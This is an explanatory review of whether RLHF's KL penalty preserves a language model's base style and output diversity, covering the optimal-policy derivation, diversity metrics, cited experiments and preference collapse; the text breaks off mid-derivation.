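# Does RLHF keep a language model's base style and diversity while maximising preference reward?

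## How RLHF works and what it means to resemble the base model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to write by predicting text; OpenAI used it for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude. Training aims to raise a score that stands in for human approval while limiting a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. Researchers disagree about how much of the original model's variety and style RLHF preserves, partly because they define resemblance to the original model differently and partly because they measure it from different starting points.

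### From text prediction to a learned reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting the model until these probabilities fit a very large body of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as minimising the divergence between the distributions of the training text and the model's output. Because the training text comes from many authors in many genres, the model has to spread its probability widely to fit it well. After a question, for example, it may continue with an answer, a joke or another question. This makes its output varied, but it also makes the model a poor assistant. Chaudhari and colleagues call this problem an objective mismatch, since matching the statistics of text is a different goal from doing what a user wants.

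RLHF usually follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 training prompts. The model's fit to held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through this data, but the team trained for sixteen passes because longer training raised both the reward score and human ratings. They also chose the final SFT model by its reward score. So optimising for preference had already made the model somewhat less faithful to the spread of human writing before any reinforcement learning took place.

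Next comes the reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. To turn these verdicts into a score, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

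Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, $r$ the score that the reward model gives, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $r$ to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. If two responses have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. A gap of one unit implies a 73 per cent chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring one, and a gap of two implies 88 per cent. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities.

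The learned reward therefore summarises votes. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one response to another, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another roughly 73 per cent of the time, so the votes contained considerable real disagreement. A single number for each response cannot record that two groups of raters like different things.

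The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained is called the policy. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) describes the loop for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, but only relative to the policy just before that update. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so keeping the policy near a fixed point requires a separate term.

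### The penalty and its point of reference

With that term included, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first expectation is the average learned reward over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ sampled from the policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays frozen during training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference. To compute it, we take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's, and average this over responses sampled from the policy. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each nat of divergence lowers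 the objective.

Suppose the reference policy gives four responses to a prompt with equal probability, and the trained policy always gives the same one of the four. The divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. At β = 0.05, a value several studies use, the penalty is about 0.07 units of reward.

The penalty is older than chat models, and its inventors wanted to protect variety. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on melodies, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory while penalising divergence from a frozen copy of the original trained network. They said they wanted to improve the melodies while preserving what the network had learned from data and the diversity of its samples. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a language model, GPT-2, with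 a reward learned from human choices. They explained that the penalty acts as a bonus for entropy, meaning spread-out probability, and keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model is reliable. In their story-continuation tasks, raters judged only style, so the penalty alone kept the text coherent and on topic.

In both of these projects the reference policy was the pretrained model, or close to it. Ziegler and colleagues lowered their model's sampling temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely words, and for the story tasks they also fine-tuned it on books. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts as the reference. They repeated the earlier rationale that the penalty encourages exploration and deters the policy "from collapsing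 to a single mode", but the penalty now kept the policy near the fine-tuned model instead of the pretrained one. Ouyang and colleagues also used a fine-tuned model as the reference for InstructGPT. According to the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference today is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

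This choice of reference is easy to overlook, and papers are not always clear about it. Sun and colleagues describe the penalty in their introduction as one on deviations from the pretrained base model, but their methods section gives the SFT model as the reference. The distinction matters a great deal for how much of the base model's style and diversity survives, because the objective above does not measure distance from the base model. The changes made by SFT remain, and the penalty even discourages reversing them, since moving back towards the base model would mean moving away from the SFT model.

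The standard version of InstructGPT has one direct tie to pretraining: a third term in the objective, weighted by γ, that rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks, and it made little difference to labellers' preferences. The term applies to the policy's predictions on pretraining documents, so it doesn't directly constrain how the policy answers users.

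Two relatives of RLHF appear throughout the evidence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective, whose optimum is known to be the reference policy reweighted towards high-reward responses. DPO uses this result to train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training on verifiable rewards keeps the reinforcement learning loop but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that many recipes for training on verifiable rewards, including those for the recent Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty, so results from these models cannot show what the penalty does.

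### Four kinds of resemblance

In the simplest sense, resembling the base model means having a low KL divergence from it, and the RLHF objective includes this quantity. KL divergence is a single number, and its value depends on which of the two models it is measured from.

Per-prompt diversity is how much a model's responses differ when a user asks the same thing repeatedly. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured it by sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scoring the diversity of each batch, and averaging the 500 scores. To measure across-prompt diversity, they took one response to each prompt and scored the diversity of the pool. A drop in the pooled score means that the model writes in much the same way whatever the question. Loss of either kind of diversity is a form of what researchers call mode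 collapse, in which output concentrates on a few responses where many would do.

Finally, a model's writing style consists of the words, openings, sentence structures and registers it tends to use. Its outputs can vary widely and still sound nothing like the base model's.

A policy can easily have one of these properties without another. A policy that has memorised one excellent answer to every question has zero per-prompt diversity, but its across-prompt diversity can still be high because the questions differ. A policy that wrote exactly what its reference would have written, but in French, would keep all the variety of meaning despite an enormous KL divergence. More troubling, a modest KL divergence allows a mannerism in every response. Suppose the reference opens one reply in twenty with "Certainly!", while the trained policy opens every reply that way and then continues just as the reference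 would after that word. The divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats in one of their experiments, for continuations only 24 tokens long.

### How researchers measure variety

Four measures recur in this literature, and a toy example shows how they differ. Suppose three models each answer "What is the best pet?" four times. One repeats the same answer, one gives the same opinion in different words, and one reuses the same sentence but names a different animal each time.

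| Four responses | EAD, single words | Mean embedding distance | Contradictions minus entailments, per pair | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dogs are best", four times | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| "Dogs are best"; "Puppies outrank everything"; "Nothing beats hounds"; "Canines win easily" | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1 | 1.4 |
| "Dogs are best"; "Cats are best"; "Fish are best"; "Birds are best" | 0.5 | 0.6 | +1 | 3.3 |

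The word counts are exact. The other columns are based on the assumptions that any two paraphrases have a similarity of 0.9, any two rival answers have a similarity of 0.4, and the classifier labels every pair as a person would.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures lexical diversity, the variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The older method divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, and it treats long texts unfairly, because the longer anyone writes the more words recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the divisor with the number of different tokens one would expect from random draws:

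$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

$N$ is the number of different tokens, $C$ the total, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. For twelve words the divisor is almost twelve, so the rival answers, with six different words, score 0.5. For 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of about 30,000, the divisor is roughly 8,500 instead of 10,000. Liu and colleagues compared scores for ten dialogue systems with human judgements of diversity. The adjustment raised the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. On text from Twitter, the adjusted score still fell as length grew, which matters here because RLHF tends to make responses longer.

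Sentence-embedding distance measures semantic diversity, or how much responses vary in meaning. A separate neural network, usually Sentence-BERT, converts each response into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of lists. A score of zero means that, by this measure, the responses all have the same meaning.

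The measure based on natural language inference (NLI) uses a classifier to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions raise the score and entailments lower it. The table uses a simple count, which published versions scale differently. Kirk and colleagues gave the classifier single sentences from the responses because whole responses were too unlike the text it was trained on.

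The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), converts similarity into a headcount. A score of 3 means that the set is as diverse as three completely dissimilar items would be. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives the computation step by step. Write the similarities between all pairs into a square matrix, divide it by the sum of its diagonal, find the eigenvalues, and take the exponential of their entropy:

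$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

For the four rival answers, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.4 everywhere else. After division by four, its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Their entropy is 1.18, which gives a score of 3.3. Four identical answers would score 1, and four unrelated answers would score 4.

Real models show the same pattern as the table's middle row, which has the richest wording and almost no variety of meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of models, from the base model through SFT, DPO and training on verifiable rewards. On story-writing prompts, the embedding distance of the version built for step-by-step reasoning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but its EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so counting only words would have shown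 a large gain in diversity.

Scores from different studies are rarely directly comparable. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, whereas Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, including the base model, whose recommended setting is 1.0. Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful differences between models on general instructions, where responses are long, and suspected this was because the measures were designed for outputs of about a sentence. The four measures don't distinguish good variety from bad, so a wrong answer among right ones raises the score. They also don't measure style directly, so a model could match the base model on every column of the table and still write in a different style.

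Researchers hold three main views on how well RLHF preserves the base model's style and diversity. Some think that with a sensible β, the KL penalty preserves most of both, because RLHF only reweights responses that the reference policy would already give. Others argue that at the usual penalty strengths, maximising a single learned reward concentrates probability on a few favoured responses, and that raters' preference for familiar text makes this worse. A third group attributes most of the loss to supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins.

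## The case that the KL penalty keeps the policy close

The view that the KL penalty preserves most of the reference policy's variety and style rests on the mathematical result that the RLHF objective has exactly one best policy, which we can write down.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

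If β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response, the optimal model would still give only one answer, or a few if several tie for the highest reward.

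With a positive β, consider the following candidate, which scales each response's reference probability up or down according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the candidate:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

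When we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof and notes that the result was already known in control research.

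An example with four possible responses shows what β does. At β = 0.1, each new probability is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{10r}$. Up to a common factor, these products are 0.4, 0.3, 1.48 and 0.00003. Dividing each by their sum, 2.18, gives the last row.

| | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | | |
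| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.58 |

At β = 1 the policy halves its use of the poor response and barely changes its use of the others, as defenders of the penalty have in mind. At β = 0.1 response C dominates, even though its reward is only 0.2 higher than A's and a rater would choose it over A only 55 per cent of the time. Responses A and B have equal rewards, so the ratio between them stays at four to three in every row. The same formula can therefore support a reassuring or a worrying account of RLHF, depending on how large β is relative to the gaps in reward.

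### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which revises a prior belief using evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In their main example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimal policy is then the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If one text has a 90 per cent chance of being inoffensive and another has a 30 per cent chance, the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's is three times as large under the optimal policy as under the reference.

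A smaller β strengthens the update. Setting β to 0.1 raises the evidence to the tenth power, as if ten independent observers had all reported the same thing. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use text-predicting models safely, in the limit of no penalty the update becomes infinite and the reward is treated as absolute truth.

The Bayesian reading is most attractive when the preference is a simple rule. Suppose a chatbot must never swear but may say anything else. The posterior is then the reference policy with the swearing responses removed, and the remaining responses keep their relative probabilities. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding responses that break the rule gives the same distribution. On this reading, RLHF builds that filter into the model's weights, and removing only bad responses should not change the model's voice or reduce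 its range of ideas.

Korbak and colleagues infer from earlier results that minimising divergence is what makes RLHF work. Reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty had degraded fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, had performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. The paper contains no experiments of its own, so the inference depends on those earlier comparisons, but it explains why adding one term could turn a method that destroys diversity into one that preserves some of it.

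The Bayesian account describes the exact optimum, which a trained network may not reach. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions that the network can represent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that models trained with reinforcement learning often show mode collapse, which shouldn't happen at the Bayesian optimum. It suggests that the direction of the KL divergence is responsible. Pretraining measures the divergence from human text to the model, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people write. RLHF measures the divergence from the policy to the pretrained model, which only lightly penalises the policy for dropping outputs that the pretrained model would produce.

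The last equation of the derivation implies that a policy's objective is below the maximum by β times the policy's divergence from π*. In the example at β = 0.1, a policy that always gives response C has a divergence from π* of −log 0.68, or 0.39 nats. This complete collapse lowers the objective by about 0.04 from its maximum of 1.08, which is less than 4 per cent, so the objective only weakly discourages it. If the divergence were taken in the other direction, the penalty for the same collapse would be infinite.

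### From the formula to the training run

Developers also have to implement the penalty correctly, and common software doesn't always do so. Computing the exact KL divergence would mean summing over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of using the estimate in training. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio of the two policies from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF does, moves the policy in the right direction on average. Adding the same quantity to the loss instead has no systematic effect at any β, because its gradient averages zero. GRPO, a successor to PPO that many developers use for training on verifiable rewards, popularised adding a less noisy estimate to the loss. This method trained stably in the paper's experiments but does not optimise the intended objective.

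When Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, the correct version gave higher accuracy both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. They did not measure diversity. Their analysis still bears on whether the penalty keeps the policy close, because two projects can report the same objective and β while restraining the policy quite differently.

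Even a correct KL penalty leaves the policy's final distance from the base model uncertain. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy exceeded the target and lowered it when the policy fell short. This makes the distance predictable, but it doesn't determine how the policy changes within that distance.

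### Evidence that closeness protects variety

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest demonstration in favour of the penalty. Their method samples a batch of responses, picks the best with a reward model, trains on it by ordinary imitation and repeats, with a KL penalty against the starting model. They measured similarity between pairs of responses drawn from the same dataset using METEOR, a word-matching score designed for translation. Two runs started from LLaMA-7B, a base model, and differed only in the KL coefficient. With a coefficient of 0, the model reached the highest rewards, but its responses became very similar to one another. At 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and similarity stayed almost the same as in base LLaMA.

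Some of the collapsed models in this project produced apologetic refusals, some produced text that presented them as part of a technology company's support team, and some ended every response with irrelevant platitudes. Mukobi and colleagues varied the KL coefficient from 0 to 0.5 over five random seeds. A wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and low similarity when they started from an instruction-tuned model than when they started from the base model.

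The reference in the two-run comparison was the base model, so the result bears directly on whether a penalty can preserve base-model variety. It applies less easily to standard RLHF because SuperHF doesn't use PPO and measures its KL penalty from the reference to the policy. That direction more heavily penalises giving low probability to outputs the reference is likely to produce, so it should preserve more of them. The similarity score also compares wording across a dataset, so it could miss a loss of diversity among responses to the same prompt.

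Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, measured per-prompt diversity directly, in a setting simple enough for proofs. They built a random network of 100 points joined by one-way links and trained a one-layer transformer to write a route from one point to another. They first used supervised training on ten sampled routes for each training pair, then reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise. Many routes are valid, and all of them earn the same reward. To measure diversity, they sampled the model 100 times for the same pair of points and counted the distinct correct routes.

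Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100 per cent, but the number of routes kept falling until the model gave only one per pair. Wang and colleagues proved that this narrowing continues, on average, even after the model has stopped making mistakes. This happens because whichever valid step the model samples by chance becomes a little more likely to be sampled again, and nothing evens out the probabilities again. As the alternatives disappeared, accuracy on unseen pairs also began to decline.

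With the penalty, the model still had many routes per pair at the end of training, and a stronger penalty preserved more of them. The penalty also lowered training accuracy, because it holds back valid steps to which the supervised model gave low probability. The theorem for this case recovers the formula derived above, except that a step's probability may also settle at exactly zero, so the penalty does not automatically revive an alternative that training has already eliminated. These results are good evidence that the penalty slows random narrowing, but they come from a tiny network whose "base model" is the model after supervised training.

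Other research suggests that reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some versions with SFT and others with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL term. At equal accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, whereas the SFT models lost a good deal. Models forgot more when their KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, was larger. A simple function of this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

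Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current outputs. It can only reinforce responses that the model already gives with some regularity, whereas SFT can pull the model towards text it would never have produced. To check this, they compared four training methods on the chemistry task. The two on-policy methods kept the model close to its starting point, while the two that trained on outside data moved it further, whether or not the method learned from wrong answers.

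The accompanying theory begins with rejection sampling. If a model answers correctly a quarter of the time, the nearest policy that is always correct discards the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, converge to this nearest policy under certain conditions. In another test on the image task, they built the nearest solution by hand and trained a model on it with SFT. That model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that staying close to the starting model protects old skills, whatever the training method.

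This result is hard to reconcile with the route-finding experiment. If training without a penalty settled on the nearest correct policy, Wang and colleagues' model should have kept its valid routes in roughly their original proportions, but it ended with only one. The conflict probably arises because the two proofs idealise training differently. Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as a reweighting of the whole distribution, while Wang and colleagues follow updates from individual samples, so random variation accumulates. Real training also uses samples, so the tendency towards nearby solutions doesn't rule out a slow loss of alternatives. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* wouldn't detect such a loss, because they check whether a model still answers correctly without measuring how many different answers it gives.

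*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but it attributes the difference to on-policy data, not to KL regularisation. Supervised training on outputs the model regenerates on each pass gave much of the same protection. If so, an RLHF policy might stay near its reference for reasons that have little to do with β.

The penalty averages over training prompts, so it measures changes in the policy's behaviour only on prompts like those. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that when a model learns one task after another, a penalty computed on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new prompts are close enough to the old ones. Similarly, a developer who trains mostly on requests for factual help has little assurance about how the model will write poems.

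### What a given divergence allows

When a policy's KL divergence from its reference is very small, Pinsker's inequality gives a useful limit on how far the policy can move. The probability of any set of responses can change by no more than the square root of half the divergence, measured in nats. For the β = 1 row of the table, with a divergence of about 0.024 nats, no category of response can gain or lose more than 11 percentage points. At 0.58 nats the limit is 54 points. Above 2 nats it exceeds 100 points and so rules nothing out. The 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set in one experiment is well above that threshold.

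As a hypothetical example, suppose a reference policy answers a request for a story with one of 100 equally likely themes and then writes about 200 tokens. KL divergence adds up along a response, so we can separate the part due to the theme from the part due to the wording. A policy that always picks the same theme, but then writes exactly as the reference would, has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the reference has 2 nats of uncertainty at each token, comparable to a choice among seven equally likely words, then a policy that always writes the same story, word for word, has a divergence of about 400 nats.

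Reducing 100 themes to one therefore adds about one per cent as much KL divergence as fixing the text completely. Averaged over the story, that is 0.023 nats per token, which would look negligible on a training chart. A user who asked for ten stories would get the same idea ten times in different words. Another policy with the same divergence could keep all 100 themes and differ from the reference only in phrasing.

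The penalty in the objective is just as small. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 4.6 nats subtracts 0.23 units from the reward. Collapsing to one theme would therefore score better than leaving the reference unchanged if that theme's reward exceeded the average by more than 0.23. With a lead of that size, raters would prefer the theme to an average one only about 56 per cent of the time. The optimum at this β would keep some of the other themes, but the penalty would not stop a training run from ending in collapse.

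Defenders of the penalty can point out that the optimal policy never eliminates a response that the reference could give, however low its reward, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive. This separates the penalised optimum from the optimum at β = 0, which gives a single answer. But the guarantee sets no lower limit on the probability, so even a policy that gives the same answer 99,999 times in 100,000 meets it. Response D in the example starts with a probability of one in ten and ends, at β = 0.1, with about one in 65,000. In batches of 16 samples, the number that Kirk and colleagues drew for each prompt, it would appear about once in 4,000 batches. Language models also assign some positive probability to every possible string of tokens, including gibberish, because of how they convert internal scores into probabilities.

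## The case that the objective and the preference data narrow the policy

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about diversity from the formula for the optimal policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses it to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the reference policy could give keeps some probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that, at common settings, even the optimal policy would put most of its probability on one kind of answer.

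Both results can be right because the two papers mean different things by collapse. In the first paper, a policy collapses only if some responses become impossible. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if all the high-reward responses have a high probability. Their definition is closer to what a user would notice, because users don't draw 100,000 samples to find a good response that has a low probability.

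The case for narrowing also includes claims about the preference data, which people often confuse with the claim about the objective. One is that the objective turns a modest majority among raters into a policy that almost always gives the response the majority prefers. Another is that raters favour familiar text, so the learned reward pushes the policy towards what is already common. The first effect requires a small β, while the second would sharpen the policy to some degree at any β.

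### How reward gaps become probability gaps

If we divide the optimum's formula for one response by the formula for another, the normalising constant $Z$ cancels. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues derive most of their conclusions from this equation. When the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, only the last term remains, and the response with the higher reward becomes $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ times as likely as the other, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward. The probability ratio therefore grows exponentially with the reward gap.

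If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater would choose the better one 52.5 per cent of the time, which is barely a preference. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response 1.1 times as often as the other. The ratio rises to 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it is $e^{100}$, a number with 44 digits.

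These figures depend on the scale of the reward as much as on β. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a published β means little unless we know how far apart the rewards are. For example, a β of 0.001 with rewards of 0 or 1 is a different setting from a β of 0.001 with a reward model whose scores range over 20 points.

When two responses have equal rewards, the last term of the equation disappears and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy. This is usual with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets the same reward. If the reference policy solves a problem by one method 95 times for every 5 times it uses another, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because lowering the penalty never promotes the rarer correct answer. But it is a success for someone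 who wants the policy to resemble its reference, since the imbalance existed before reinforcement learning started.

If the rarer response has the higher reward, β determines which of the two the policy favours. They are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. At β = 0.05, a response that is 20 times rarer needs a reward only 0.15 higher to be equally likely, a gap that corresponds to a 54 per cent preference. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this with a simulated choice among 100 tokens, in which one group had a reward of 0.75 and another, rarer in the reference, had a reward of 1.0. The equation gives a crossover at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched to the higher-reward group between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

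A weaker penalty therefore doesn't always reduce variety. In the previous section's example with four responses, C had the highest reward but half the reference probability of A. At β = 0.29, the optimum gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.36, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.01. It nearly eliminates the poor response, D, and spreads probability over the three good ones more evenly than the reference did. C starts to displace the others only when β falls below 0.29.

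### Why reversing the KL divergence is not enough

The penalty in RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, from the policy to the reference. Many researchers blame this direction for mode collapse and propose the forward divergence, from the reference to the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this advice to a case that differs from language models, in which a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Minimising the reverse divergence places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward divergence stretches it over both. The choice of divergence matters in that case because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks can match the target exactly under either divergence, so the result depends on the target.

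Changing the penalty changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, slightly larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response with a reward close to the maximum has a small denominator and so a large probability. Applied to the same four responses, the two formulas give these results:

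| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.00002 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.01 | 0.000000004 | 0.000000003 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

At β = 0.1, the forward penalty barely helps A and B and mainly preserves the poor response's share. At β = 0.01, it does much better than the reverse penalty because A keeps a 2 per cent share, but C still has 96 per cent. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so the forward penalty preserves the reference policy's imbalance between them, just as the reverse penalty does.

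GX-Chen and colleagues add that training on reward with a forward penalty isn't the same as minimising a forward divergence from a fixed target, so the intuition that the policy will cover every peak doesn't carry over. The direction of the divergence is therefore a weaker explanation of mode collapse than *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggested, though it affects how quickly the alternatives vanish as β falls. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more qualified than the title. It attributes the shape of the target jointly to the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty.

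### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The argument so far does not depend on where the rewards come from. In RLHF, they come from human preference judgments. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to minority preferences. They introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores them.

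Suppose a user asks for a drink recommendation, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the response that suggests coffee to the one that suggests tea. A reward model that fits these votes perfectly gives coffee a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Putting this into the equation for the log ratio, and taking exponentials, gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{coffee})}{\pi^*(\text{tea})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{coffee})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{tea})} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

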